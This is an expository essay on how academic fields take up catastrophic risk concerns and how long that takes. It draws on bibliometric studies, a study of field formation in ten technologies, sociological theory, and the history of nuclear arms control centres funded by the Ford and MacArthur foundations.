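# How academic fields take up new catastrophic risk concerns, and how fast

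## What counts as a field taking up a concern, and how can the pace be measured?

Over the past century scientists have warned of several global dangers: nuclear war, climate change, the loss of the ozone layer, asteroid impacts, engineered organisms and, most recently, advanced AI. Some of these warnings grew into research subjects with grants, journals and professors. Others attracted interest only briefly, or stayed for decades with a few people at the edge of a discipline. *Uptake* is the process by which members of an academic field begin to treat a concern as something to research, fund and teach. *Institutionalisation* is the stage of uptake at which the concern has its own lasting centres, societies, journals, courses and posts. Historians' estimates of how long this takes depend a good deal on what they count as the beginning and the end.

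### The risks

A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that overwhelms a region or a country. The U.S. Code describes a catastrophic incident as one that causes casualties, damage, mass evacuations or disruption severely affecting the population, economy or government of "an area". A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of death or serious loss of well-being for a large share of humanity. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives a permanent global collapse and a long-lasting global dictatorship as examples of such a loss.

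These definitions are unsettled. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites two thresholds for a global catastrophe. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses a tenth of the world's population, now roughly 800 million people. The U.S. Code counts only human extinction as existential risk. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveyed the candidate definitions because she found it "not completely clear" what existential catastrophe means. She asks, among other things, whether a catastrophe is existential because of how history turns out or because of how much it worsens humanity's prospects at the time. Anyone who counts the papers on a risk has to settle on a definition first, if only by choosing a search term.

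### How a subject enters a university

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, written for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, lists the usual ways to grow a field: workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and centres. It concludes that funding them often works. They take time because most of them depend on one another.

A researcher who already holds a salaried post applies for a grant. If the funder's academic reviewers approve the application, the grant pays for PhD students and junior researchers to spend several years on their projects. They publish in existing journals at first and perhaps later in one of their own. They meet at workshops and may eventually form a learned society. A university may give them a centre, though centres often depend on grants and lose their staff when the grants end. The subject tends to become permanent when it is taught, because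 a department that offers a course every year needs someone to give it. A person with a permanent post can also train students who go on to look for similar posts. Until that happens, students avoid the subject because they see no posts in it, and departments don't create any because they see no candidates.

Departments also hire by discipline, but new subjects tend to span several, so a researcher working on one may not be an obvious candidate for any department. In *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022) analysed about 1.46 million papers from arXiv, a preprint repository where authors label each paper with one or more fields. Papers from a field's earliest stage had more labels on average than papers from its late decline (2.36 against 2.05), and the fields they combined were less closely related.

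Peer review slows uptake in a similar way. When a subject has no specialists yet, its first papers and proposals go to reviewers from neighbouring fields, who apply the standards of those fields. Tenure, the permanent post that a university grants after some years of probation, can both help and hinder a move to a new subject. Tenured academics are freer to change direction, but they have usually spent a career on something else. Those still seeking tenure need the approval of senior colleagues, so they do well to choose a topic that those colleagues already respect.

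The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, define such a movement as a collective effort to win acceptance for a research programme that established scholars contest. Those scholars resist partly because the new programme may take scarce money, posts and prestige from older ones. Interviewed by Muehlhauser (2014) in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Frickel called the common belief that the best new ideas drive science "largely mistaken". In his view, ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances. This theory is drawn from case studies, and it probably doesn't explain the whole delay before a field takes up a concern, since even an unopposed concern would have to wait for its first PhD students to finish.

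### Five markers and the lag

Historians can date several points in this process, though some of the dates may be disputed. The table lists five of these points, with years for an invented field.

| Marker of uptake | What has to happen | Year in the invented field |
|---|---|---|
| First published technical warning | Someone publishes an account of how the harm would come about, with evidence or calculations that others can check | 0 |
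| First dedicated grant or programme | A funder pays for work on the concern itself, and not just on a neighbouring subject | 4 |
| First lasting institution | A society, journal or centre opens and survives | 9 |
| Regular teaching and posts | Universities repeat courses on the subject and advertise jobs in it | 20 |
| Self-sustaining field | Money and researchers keep coming without any particular small group of people or funders | Not yet |

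A *lag* is the number of years between the first published technical warning and a stated later marker. The invented field therefore has a lag of 4 years to its first grant, 9 to its journal and 20 to regular posts. A writer could accurately cite the first figure to show that academics respond quickly or the last to show that they respond slowly. Comparisons between fields also depend on the marker. Suppose a second field gets its first grant in year 8, its journal in year 10 and its posts in year 14. It is slower than the first field by two markers and faster by the third. A sentence such as "it took the field a decade" is therefore hard to interpret unless the writer names the marker.

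The markers don't have to appear in this order, either. A rich donor can endow a centre before any public funder opens a programme. A journal can also close after five years, making it unclear whether the field ever had a lasting institution.

The fifth marker requires the most judgement from a historian. If a single foundation pays for all the posts in year 20, the invented field looks healthy but would collapse if the foundation lost interest. Snodin, who studied ten technology fields with Megan Kinniment, bases his definition of a self-sustaining field on this kind of dependence. He and Kinniment judged that quantum computing was not self-sustaining in 1993, just before Peter Shor published his algorithm for factoring large numbers, but was by 1996, when US government agencies were organising workshops and calling for proposals. They were less sure about cultured meat, which they judged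 was not yet self-sustaining in 2010, a call Snodin describes as "fairly borderline", but was by 2013. A difference of two or three years between two fields on this marker is within the margin of error.

Lags are also harder to measure in young fields. An observer who looks at the invented field in year 12 knows only that its lag to regular posts is more than 12 years. Statisticians call such a value censored. Dropping the censored cases and averaging the rest makes uptake look faster than it is, because the slowest fields are the most likely to be left out.

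### Ways of measuring, and what they miss

Dates show the order of events but not their size. Researchers mostly measure size with *bibliometrics*, which uses counts of publications, citations and co-authorships to measure research.

The simplest method is to count papers that contain certain words. Jehn and colleagues searched the open catalogue OpenAlex for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437 documents. They note that the relevant literature is much larger, since most people who study pandemics or nuclear war never use either phrase. The search also returned irrelevant documents, such as medical papers in which the "existential risk" is a patient's illness. The team grouped the documents by shared references, read titles and abstracts, and removed eight irrelevant groups and three small groups with very few relevant documents. Some false hits and passing mentions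 still remained in the yearly totals. The upward trend is more reliable than the totals, because a separate bibliography that researchers had tagged by hand showed a similar rise.

Counts can also fall for reasons other than waning concern. In 2020 the yearly number of documents dropped, even though papers on pandemics increased. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had put other risks aside to work on COVID-19.

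A longer keyword list helps only to a point. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used hand-compiled lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check each matching paper. It kept 6,442 papers and scored each one by the proportion of its matched keywords that came from the safety list. This classified 2,874 papers as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed. A different list would have classified some papers differently, and AI researchers disagree about where to draw the line between safety and ethics.

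Some studies use the subject categories that a professional society or a repository maintains instead of word lists. These categories don't cover a new subject's first years, because a subject gets its own category only after somebody decides that it deserves one.

Raw counts have another fault, which is that science as a whole keeps growing. Singh and colleagues found that the number of papers on arXiv doubled about every six years, so a field there could double its output in six years and merely keep its place. They therefore worked with the field's share,

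*f* = *n* / *N*,

where *n* is the number of papers in the field in a given year and *N* is the number of papers in the whole repository that year. In machine learning the correction is larger still. According to the figures in *Whose Safety?* (2026), the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main conferences in the field, accepted 687 papers in 2020 and 3,703 in 2025. A topic with 20 papers there in 2020 and 60 in 2025 would have tripled its count while its share fell from 2.9% to 1.6%.

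A topic can lose share without losing its researchers, so share isn't simply the better measure. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) describes this pattern at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, where work on older topics such as optimisation continued in large volume but its share shrank as papers on language models multiplied. Share is a fair guide to how much of a discipline's attention a concern has won, but a journal or a society needs a certain number of authors and members, whatever fraction of the discipline they make up. The choice of *N* matters too, because a concern can fill one field's journals and be almost absent from those of a neighbouring field.

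Co-authorship networks show whether the people who write on a subject work with one another, which neither number does. Singh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which, roughly, scattered groups joined into one connected community as a field emerged. But these networks leave out people who write alone, as many philosophers and historians do, and building them requires telling apart authors who share a name. For their own analysis of authors, Singh and colleagues could use only those with a unique identifier. A dense network also doesn't show whether one funder is paying for all the work.

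Founding dates of centres, societies and journals are easy to find and hard to dispute, but they do not show how many people an organisation employed or how long it lasted. Opinion surveys can reach researchers who have published nothing on a subject, which no bibliometric method can do. However, their results depend on how the questions are worded, and people who care about a risk are probably more willing to respond.

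Surveys measure belief, and many members of a discipline can believe a risk is real while the discipline does almost no research on it. A physicist may think nuclear war quite likely but spend her career on superconductors, because no other work would help her win grants, get published or advance in her department. A researcher can also accept funding to study a risk and conclude that it is small. The five markers track research and teaching, so a field can meet all of them while its members still disagree about how great the danger is.

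A concern's effect on policy is separate from its uptake by a field. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Frickel gives the example of climate change in the United States, where scientists produced more and better data while an organised opposition blocked meaningful policy. A country can also pass laws about a concern while the research field is still small. In December 2022 the United States enacted the definitions of global catastrophic and existential risk now in the U.S. Code, and required the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and report to Congress within a year, then every ten years. At the time, researchers worldwide were publishing only about 150 documents a year that used either term.

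### When the clock starts, and which fields are missing

Any lag depends on its starting date, which is hard to settle. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and a volume that he co-edited made "global catastrophic risk" current in 2008. Jehn and colleagues trace the underlying ideas back to the atomic scientists who warned of nuclear weapons after the Second World War and to Isaac Asimov's book *A Choice of Catastrophes*. Existential risk studies, the small interdisciplinary field that studies these risks as a class, looks fast if the lag is measured from the introduction of the term. Measuring from the first atomic warnings adds more than half a century. Requiring a *technical* warning narrows the choice by ruling out novels and general forebodings, but people can still disagree about how much calculation is enough. Snodin and Kinniment measure from the year in which someone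 first deliberately explored a technology, so their intervals aren't directly comparable with lags measured from a warning.

Hindsight also biases these dates. Once a field is famous, historians look for its forerunners and usually find some, which makes its start date earlier and its measured lag longer. Few people look for the forerunners of a subject that never became established.

Neglecting such subjects leads to *survivorship bias*, the error of studying only the fields that succeeded. Suppose that scientists issue twenty warnings, and that four become established fields, all with a charismatic founder. If twelve of the other sixteen also had one, studying only the four would exaggerate how much a charismatic founder matters. The same bias may affect Coefficient Giving's finding that the obvious methods of building a field often work. Measuring how often they work would require a list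 of the workshops and fellowships that led nowhere, but failed efforts are poorly documented.

Snodin and Kinniment tried to include failures but found them hard to identify. Only two of their ten fields had not become self-sustaining, and Snodin says the choice of those two probably reflects the circles he and Kinniment moved in. Large datasets don't remove this difficulty. Singh and colleagues began with 175 fields but fitted their curve only to the 72 that had at least ten years of activity and a single peak at least three years from either end of the data. These conditions make sense for fitting a curve, but they exclude fields that ended early, faded and revived, or were still growing, which are the most relevant cases for judging how a new warning will fare.

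A better sample would include everything that scientists described as a global danger in a given decade, and researchers would track each warning whether or not anything came of it. Frickel wanted something similar for intellectual movements in general, with comparisons across disciplines and over long periods instead of single case studies. In 2014 he told Muehlhauser that he was still working out how to identify the movements systematically.

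## How long do new research fields usually take to establish themselves?

The best available figure is a median of 18 years, which Snodin and Kinniment found across eight fields. They measured from the year someone first deliberately worked on a technology to the year the academic field around it became self-sustaining. They chose the fields themselves and dated them by judgement. In all eight, researchers set out to build something, whereas researchers who take up a catastrophic risk want to understand or prevent something. The figure is therefore only a rough guide to how long a field takes to establish itself after a warning.

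Sociologists, economists and physicists have also studied how fields form. They don't give another estimate in years, but their work helps explain why one field takes 5 years to establish itself and another takes 63.

### Ten technology fields

Snodin and Kinniment looked for fields with a clear technological goal and a large role for academics. They preferred recent fields and big ones, partly because data on big fields are easier to find. For most fields, they spent 10 to 20 hours gathering data, largely from Wikipedia and web searches. They recorded whether each of 29 factors was present in each year, usually from 1920 to 2020. These factors included an early prototype and more than $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from funders who accepted that the work might well fail.

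Snodin and Kinniment also picked the year in which each field became self-sustaining. To qualify, a field needed many research groups, a range of funders and agreement on its main problems. *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* gives their reasons for each date.

| Field | Self-sustaining from | Main reason for choosing that year |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admitted that they had fusion reactor programmes |
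| Artificial intelligence | 1956 | Researchers agreed on the field's foundations and aims at the Dartmouth workshop |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Scientists made the first fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | Two papers in one issue of *Nature* described the first engineered circuits of genes |
| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | The United States began a national nanotechnology programme, and several groups were active |
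| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Researchers found a way to avoid the extreme inflammation that injected mRNA caused |
| Cultured meat | 2013 | Developers unveiled a prototype burger in public |

The eight fields took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years, with genetic circuits the quickest and cultured meat the slowest. The other two fields had not become self-sustaining when Snodin wrote, 31 years after one originated and 40 years after the other did. They were atomically precise manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology that aims to build objects molecule by molecule, and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), a programme for repairing the damage that ageing does to the body.

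Both extremes depend on the starting dates. A reader suspected that the report counted from the bare idea for cultured meat but from some later stage for genetic circuits, which could by itself have put them at opposite ends of the list. Snodin replied that both counts start with deliberate work. He and Kinniment believed that Willem van Eelen was already trying to develop cultured meat in the 1950s, and they knew of nobody who worked on genetic circuits until much later. Even so, for long stretches of the 63 years, cultured meat had a few believers and hardly anything that a university would recognise as a field.

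The median leaves out the two fields that had not succeeded. To include them, Snodin used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for censored data that counts each field only for as long as it was observed. This gives a mean of 31 years, compared with 23.5 for the eight successes alone. The 31-year figure is fragile because cultured meat is the only field left in the data after year 40. The method in effect assumes that the two unsuccessful fields will succeed in year 63, as cultured meat did, but they may never succeed. Five of the ten fields had become self-sustaining by year 19, a result that doesn't depend on this assumption.

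Snodin warns against treating any of these numbers as a forecast for a typical field. He and Kinniment tended to choose ambitious technologies, which may take longer than most. A field can also stop being self-sustaining. They followed AI only until 1974, and Snodin notes that this arguably happened to AI at some point between 1960 and 2000.

### What the successful fields had in common

By the time they became self-sustaining, most of the eight fields had risk-tolerant funding, practical designs, early prototypes and a small network of researchers in regular contact. Most also had a high-profile paper, a sense that the goal was possible and important, and rich or powerful people who wanted the technology. Each of these features was present in at least six fields, and most fields had lacked it 20 years earlier.

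Some of this is close to true by definition because, as Snodin points out, a field can hardly attract steady money and researchers without having funding and a few researchers who know one another. The prototypes are more informative. In all eight fields, the first prototype appeared between the origin year and the year the field became self-sustaining.

Part of the delay was a wait for tools. In five of the eight fields, relevant advances in fabrication came roughly 10 to 25 years before the field became self-sustaining. Ned Seeman worked on DNA nanotechnology for about 20 years before the methods for making and analysing DNA structures were good enough to draw in many other groups, so a long lag doesn't prove that academics were stubborn. The wait for genetic circuits was only 5 years, but biologists had spent two decades improving the techniques and collecting the data the field needed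 before work on them began. A short lag may therefore only mean that the lag was measured from a late starting point.

Most of the eight fields became self-sustaining without a prestigious advocate, international competition, commercial products or much public awareness. Government interest also seemed unnecessary, though this was less clear. These things may still help. Snodin thinks Richard Feynman's interest probably helped quantum computing at the start, and he suspects that prestigious advocates are rarer than prototypes partly because they are harder to get.

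Risk-tolerant funding wasn't enough by itself. All eight fields that became self-sustaining had it first, but some had it for more than ten years before that happened, and the two unsuccessful fields also had it for a decade or more. The number of factors a field had was a better guide. A field with fewer than 13 of the 29 was unlikely to become self-sustaining in the following year, while one with more than 20 had a fairly good chance. Snodin takes this as mild evidence that fields need many kinds of support, and that a single well-aimed intervention is unlikely to establish one.

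Atomically precise manufacturing and SENS looked much like the successful fields on most factors. The obvious differences were that neither had an early prototype and both faced pushback from mainstream scientists. All eight successful fields had a prototype and were free of such pushback in the year they became self-sustaining. Two cases are too few to establish that scientific opposition causes new fields to fail. A very ambitious goal could explain both the missing prototypes and the pushback. Pushback also tended to appear as a field acquired other factors, so some of it may arise because the field has become more visible.

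The coding is also a weakness, because the same person recorded a field's factors and chose its date, and may have favoured a year in which several factors appeared at once. Snodin checked how well the number of factors predicted the chosen date at different intervals, and found a jump in accuracy at exactly zero years, which he calls "a bit suspicious". Real turning points, such as Shor's algorithm, could produce the same jump. The general link between the number of factors and success held when he dropped three fields at random or shifted the dates by a few years, but he says the data can't establish causes.

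It isn't clear how these results apply to a field that studies a danger. Researchers don't build a small working version of a catastrophe to show that they are on the right track. A measurement or computer model that other scientists can check may partly serve the same purpose, but this can't be tested with Snodin and Kinniment's data. Such a field also has no product to sell, so the kind of investors who helped cultured meat have less reason to fund it. But governments fund some research out of fear. Military or other strategic concerns seem to have prompted the first work on AI, fusion and quantum computing, and in 1951 a false report of controlled fusion convinced several countries that a race had already begun.

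### When do contested ideas win support?

Frickel and Gross approached the question from the side of the scholars involved. They drew on successful and failed movements to ask when a contested research programme is likely to emerge, gain prestige and become stable. Their answer consists of four propositions, which Muehlhauser summarises in his interview with Frickel:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the main tendencies in their field.
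2. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to key resources, such as funding, jobs, equipment and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed when its members have places where they can spend time with potential recruits.
4. Its success depends on whether its members present their ideas in ways that fit the concerns of their audience.

All four are plausible, so it is worth asking what evidence would count against them. They are claims about likelihood, so a single exception would not refute any of them.

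The proposition about complaints would be weakened if movements arose just as often in disciplines whose leading scholars were content. Testing this would require data on disciplines without movements as well as those with them. Snodin's finding that fields can do without a prestigious advocate concerns a later stage, so it doesn't contradict the proposition. A famous scientist can also complain about her discipline without advocating a particular replacement. The complaints may arise when new people enter a discipline. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, a blog post on the theory, gives Frickel and Gross's example of women and African American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that the accepted views didn't match their own experience.

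The claim about resources would be wrong if well-funded movements did no better than poorly funded ones. Atomically precise manufacturing and SENS both had money for years without becoming self-sustaining, which is weak evidence against the claim. But Snodin's eight successes all had money too, so his data are at least compatible with funding being helpful but not sufficient.

Movements recruit at laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments, where an advocate with a position can win over colleagues and students in person. But a movement that is already succeeding can afford more conferences, so the number of conferences partly measures success. A fair test would be to count conferences early and then see which movements grew.

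The proposition about presentation is the hardest to test, because a historian who knows that a movement succeeded can nearly always find something in its message that suited its audience. To avoid this, scholars would have to rate the messages of several movements before knowing whether each one succeeded.

Understanding Society also objects to the name "general theory". In the blog's view, Frickel and Gross offer generalisations about helpful conditions, with little detail on how particular institutions, networks and funding sources changed particular fields. Without that detail, we may know that jobs and conferences improve a movement's chances, but not whether success will take five years or thirty.

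How long a field takes to establish itself may also depend on the period. Frickel, who has written a history of genetic toxicology, told Muehlhauser that new fields might come in waves, as political protests do. He mentioned social psychology and criminology in the 1930s, then women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s, when universities began to create degree programmes in them. Protest movements sometimes build networks and create openings that later movements use, and he wanted to know whether intellectual movements do the same. He considered his examples far from complete. If he is right, a warning made during a wave should spread faster than an equally good one made between waves, and a median that pools fields from the 1950s to the 2010s would hide the difference.

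### How much do established scientists slow things down?

Opposition is hard to measure because a researcher who decides to stay out of a field leaves no record of the decision. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) addressed this problem by studying what happened to small areas of biomedical research after a leading scientist in the area died. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it.

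From a list of 12,935 elite life scientists, they took the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The median age at death was 61. They then collected the papers from each scientist's final five years on which he or she was the last author, a position life scientists normally reserve for the head of the laboratory. For each of these papers, an algorithm used keywords, titles and abstracts to find other papers on the same subject, and the resulting group was treated as a subfield. The 3,076 subfields contained about 76 papers on average at the time of the scientist's death.

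For comparison the team built 31,142 subfields around equally eminent scientists who were still alive. They matched the starting papers by journal and year, number of authors and citations, and the scientists by age. They could then compare the change in a subfield that had lost its star with the change over the same years in similar subfields that had not. In simplified form, their model is

expected papers per year = exp(*βD* + controls),

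where *D* is 1 for a subfield in the years after its star has died, and 0 otherwise. The controls allow for the subfield's age, the calendar year, its permanent features and any shift that both groups share around the time of the death. For papers by people who had never written with the star, *β* was 0.082, which corresponds to an increase of 8.6%.

Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%. Total output rose by about 5%, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Outsiders' output kept growing, and after five years it fully offset the collaborators' decline.

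Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield, although many were experienced scientists from elsewhere. Rivals already in the subfield accounted for little of the growth. The newcomers mostly worked on its central topics but cited literature from outside it. Their papers were unusually influential. The number that ranked in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise. The newcomers seldom overturned the subfield's accepted views.

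The stars had probably not used official positions to keep outsiders out. In the five years before their deaths, only 3 of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, and another 3 edited journals. After a star's death, outsiders' papers rose by about 13% in subfields where the star's citations were above the median. Where they were below the median, the increase was about 4% and could easily have been due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of a very eminent scientist discourages outsiders. Former collaborators may continue to deter them after the death, since the increase was generally smaller where collaborators held influential positions or took more of the funding. These comparisons between subgroups are only correlations, and many of the differences are uncertain.

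Established scientists can therefore slow a new line of work without opposing it, which Frickel and Gross may underrate by focusing on open contests over resources. But the effect is moderate. An increase of 8.6% after a scientist's death doesn't suggest that newcomers had been shut out completely, and earlier researchers who tested Planck's claim found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices do. The study also covered subfields that already existed, so it doesn't show how many years a completely new subject has to wait. Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying the results to sciences with a different structure.

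### When scattered groups become one community

Physicists have used co-authorship networks to look for when a field comes together. At first the network consists of many small clusters of people who have written together. Later most of the clusters join up, and a chain of co-authors links nearly any two authors.

Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, found this change in all nine fields that they studied, which ranged from string theory to bird flu. They argue that it happens when researchers come to share questions, concepts and methods, and that policymakers could use it as a sign that a topic has become a field. The number of co-authorship links *E* grew with the number of authors *N* roughly as

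*E* = *A* *N*<sup>*α*</sup>,

where *A* and *α* differ between fields. Each link connects two people, so the average author has 2*E*/*N* = 2*A* *N*<sup>*α*−1</sup> co-authors. If *α* is 1, this average stays the same however many people join. In sustainability science *α* was 1.27, so a tenfold increase in authors raised the average by about 86%. The clusters become more likely to join as the average rises.

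By contrast, earlier work found an *α* consistent with 1 for cold fusion, the disputed claim that nuclear fusion can take place at around room temperature. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, report that researchers in such "pathological" fields seem never to join up into one large collaboration network, even when there are many authors and hundreds of publications. A subject can therefore attract plenty of researchers without becoming an established field. But cold fusion is a single case, and it failed because other laboratories couldn't reliably reproduce its central result, so a sound warning that academics ignored might leave a quite different network.

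The formation of one large cluster may also be weaker evidence that researchers' ideas have converged than Bettencourt and Kaiser hope. Networks with random links also form one large cluster once they have enough links per member, so larger research teams could produce the change even if the researchers' ideas stayed as far apart as before. Bettencourt and Kaiser also claim that all fields approach this transition in the same mathematical way, but they call their evidence suggestive because most of the nine fields gave noisy data near the critical point.

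The method also does not give a lag in years. Bettencourt and Kaiser measure a field's progress by its number of authors because growth over time differs so much between fields. Even by that measure, fields do not come together at a standard size. The clusters joined at 171 authors in quantum computing, 915 in string theory and 1,460 in nanotechnology. The lowest figure, 18 authors for H5N1 bird flu, and the highest, 6,285 for sustainability science, both come from subjects concerned with threats. Bird flu researchers had far more co-authors each, as expected in a science where large teams publish together. This probably explains more of the gap than any difference in how seriously the two groups took the danger.

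## How did nuclear war become a university subject, and why did parts of it lapse?

Scientists organised against nuclear war within months of the first atomic bombs, but American universities had few lasting centres for arms control until the 1970s, when the Ford Foundation decided to pay for them. The field later shrank as foundations lost interest. Research on how a nuclear war would change the climate rose and fell much faster. The first paper appeared in 1982 and an international assessment followed in 1986, but the research had nearly stopped by the early 1990s. It started again in 2007.

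### A movement without posts

The movement began at the University of Chicago, among scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, describe how these scientists helped produce the Franck report of June 1945, whose signatories predicted a dangerous and costly arms race and argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. The Chicago group then founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which published its first issue four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Many of the same people helped set up the Federation of Atomic Scientists, now the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation lobbied officials in Washington, while the *Bulletin* wrote for the public from Chicago. In 1947 the *Bulletin* put a clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight.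 After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, its editor moved the hands to three minutes to midnight.

Both organisations still exist, so less than a year passed between the warning and the first lasting institution. But neither offered young scholars an academic career in the subject. Hans Bethe, a leading Manhattan Project physicist, wrote about the hydrogen bomb for the *Bulletin* and *Scientific American* and argued for arms control, but he remained a physics professor at Cornell. Students who wanted to follow him would have had to become physicists first and take up arms control in their spare time.

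The scientists had the high status that Frickel and Gross expect of a movement's founders. But the scientists objected to what governments might do with physics, not to how physicists did research. They had no new research programme to defend against their colleagues, and so little reason to ask their departments for posts.

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists signed a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Two years later Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk. Beard and Bronson, writing when Bronson ran the *Bulletin*, credit the conferences with vital background work for the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and two later treaties. It is hard to know how the treaties would have fared without Pugwash, but its effect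 on the academic field is easier to trace. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, and Ruth Adams, an editor at the *Bulletin*, attended the first conference. Doty later led Harvard's arms control centre, and Adams directed the programme that became the field's largest source of foundation money.

### Arms control and peace research

Around 1960, scholars turned the general fear of nuclear war into a body of theory. The main texts were a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and *Strategy and Arms Control*, a book by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. Schelling and Halperin thought of arms control as military cooperation between enemies to make war less likely, limit the destruction if war came, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. Disarmament was one possible means, but some kinds could make war more likely.

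Much of the reasoning concerns whether either side could gain by striking first. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and an attacker must aim two warheads at an enemy missile to be fairly sure of destroying it. If each missile carries one warhead, a disarming attack would take 200 missiles, and the attacker has only 100. If each missile carries three warheads, 67 missiles are enough, and the attacker has 33 left to threaten the other country's cities. Each side then has reason to fear a surprise attack, and so to fire early in a crisis, even though neither has more missiles than before. A treaty that limited warheads per missile, or left both sides with missiles hidden in submarines, could do more to prevent war than one that only cut the number of missiles.

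Research on nuclear war needs physics, economics and military history, and no existing department taught all three. For a long time this mattered less because the US government paid for much of the research without asking universities to create posts. The Air Force set up the RAND Corporation in 1946, and academics moved back and forth between RAND and their universities. From 1960 an advisory group called Jason employed physicists during their summer leave. Other scholars worked under contract. In 1967, The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's International Affairs Center* listed a study of arms control and Sino-Soviet relations for the US arms control agency, and another for the Department of Defense on whether countries could agree to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The centre refused classified work, so its scholars could publish. But a contract ended when the scholar delivered the study,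 and it provided no money to train a successor.

Peace research developed alongside arms control, and its journals and institutes appeared earlier. Peace researchers studied the causes of war in general, and many rejected nuclear deterrence, which most arms controllers accepted. Scholars at the University of Michigan founded the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 1957. In Oslo, Johan Galtung and his colleagues opened a peace research institute in 1959 and started the *Journal of Peace Research* in 1964. Sweden's government established the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in 1966. These European institutes had steady public funding and their own staff, and they continued after the Cold War ended. The United States had no close equivalent. Congress founded the United States Institute of Peace in 1984, but in its early years it did little for universities beyond funding doctoral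 fellowships.

### Ford pays for successors

By the early 1970s, the people who had worked on arms control since the war were growing old. Doty and McGeorge Bundy, the president of the Ford Foundation, worried that nobody would replace them. Bundy was an establishment figure, a former Harvard dean who had become President Kennedy's national security adviser. In the White House he had opposed informal talks between American and Soviet scientists when they were proposed by Leo Szilard, a maverick physicist who had tried before the war to keep fission research secret. He was more receptive to Doty. According to Harvard legend, the two men planned the university centres over martinis at a summer meeting in Colorado.

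In March 1973, the Ford Foundation's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on international security and arms control. Bundy avoided the foundation's normal procedures, and the money went out quickly. Harvard received the largest grant, $3 million by one account, and Cornell received $400,000 over five years. MIT, Stanford and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva received grants at about the same time. Harvard spent much of its share on people, supporting eleven graduate and postdoctoral fellows in the first year, and 21 research fellows and a directing staff of four in the second. More than 400 fellows went through the Harvard programme over the next quarter of a century. In 1976 the programme also launched *International Security*, which became one of the field's main journals.

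In 1977 Ford gave Harvard another $4 million. The Harvard Crimson's *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence* said the money would expand the programme into a full centre and endow it permanently. Ira Jackson, an associate dean, said the centre would no longer have to do ["job shop"](The Harvard Crimson) studies for the government or depend on grants that a funder might not renew.

Cornell shows how weak such arrangements can be. The chemist Franklin Long had founded its Peace Studies Program in 1970, before Ford's money arrived. In 1978 Ford offered $500,000 towards a permanent endowment if Cornell would add $250,000 and pay the programme $30,000 a year, rising over time. Cornell accepted, and its president promised to seek more endowment money. In 1983 a vice president drafted a memo admitting that the university had not done so. The programme's members say that the annual payments never came either,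 and Ford didn't enforce the agreement. The programme survived, but on less money than Ford had intended.

| What appeared | Year | Years after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | 1945 | 0 |
| Pugwash conferences and the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* | 1957 | 12 |
| *Daedalus* issue on arms control | 1960 | 15 |
| Ford's grants for university centres | 1973 | 28 |
| *International Security* | 1976 | 31 |

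Ford's grants came in 1973, when the field had a body of theory to teach, an ageing generation of experts and a friend, Bundy, in charge of a large foundation. This timing doesn't fit the idea that universities respond when danger is greatest, because the Cuban missile crisis had passed eleven years earlier and the superpowers were signing arms control agreements. Bundy's part was partly luck, and without him the centres might have come later or to different universities.

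### MacArthur arrives and leaves

The MacArthur Foundation began its peace and security programme in 1984, when fear of nuclear war had revived. Adams was its first director, and over seven years she helped give $133 million to 655 recipients. The money paid for graduate fellowships, workshops and research at universities, including work by anthropologists and sociologists who had rarely studied security before.

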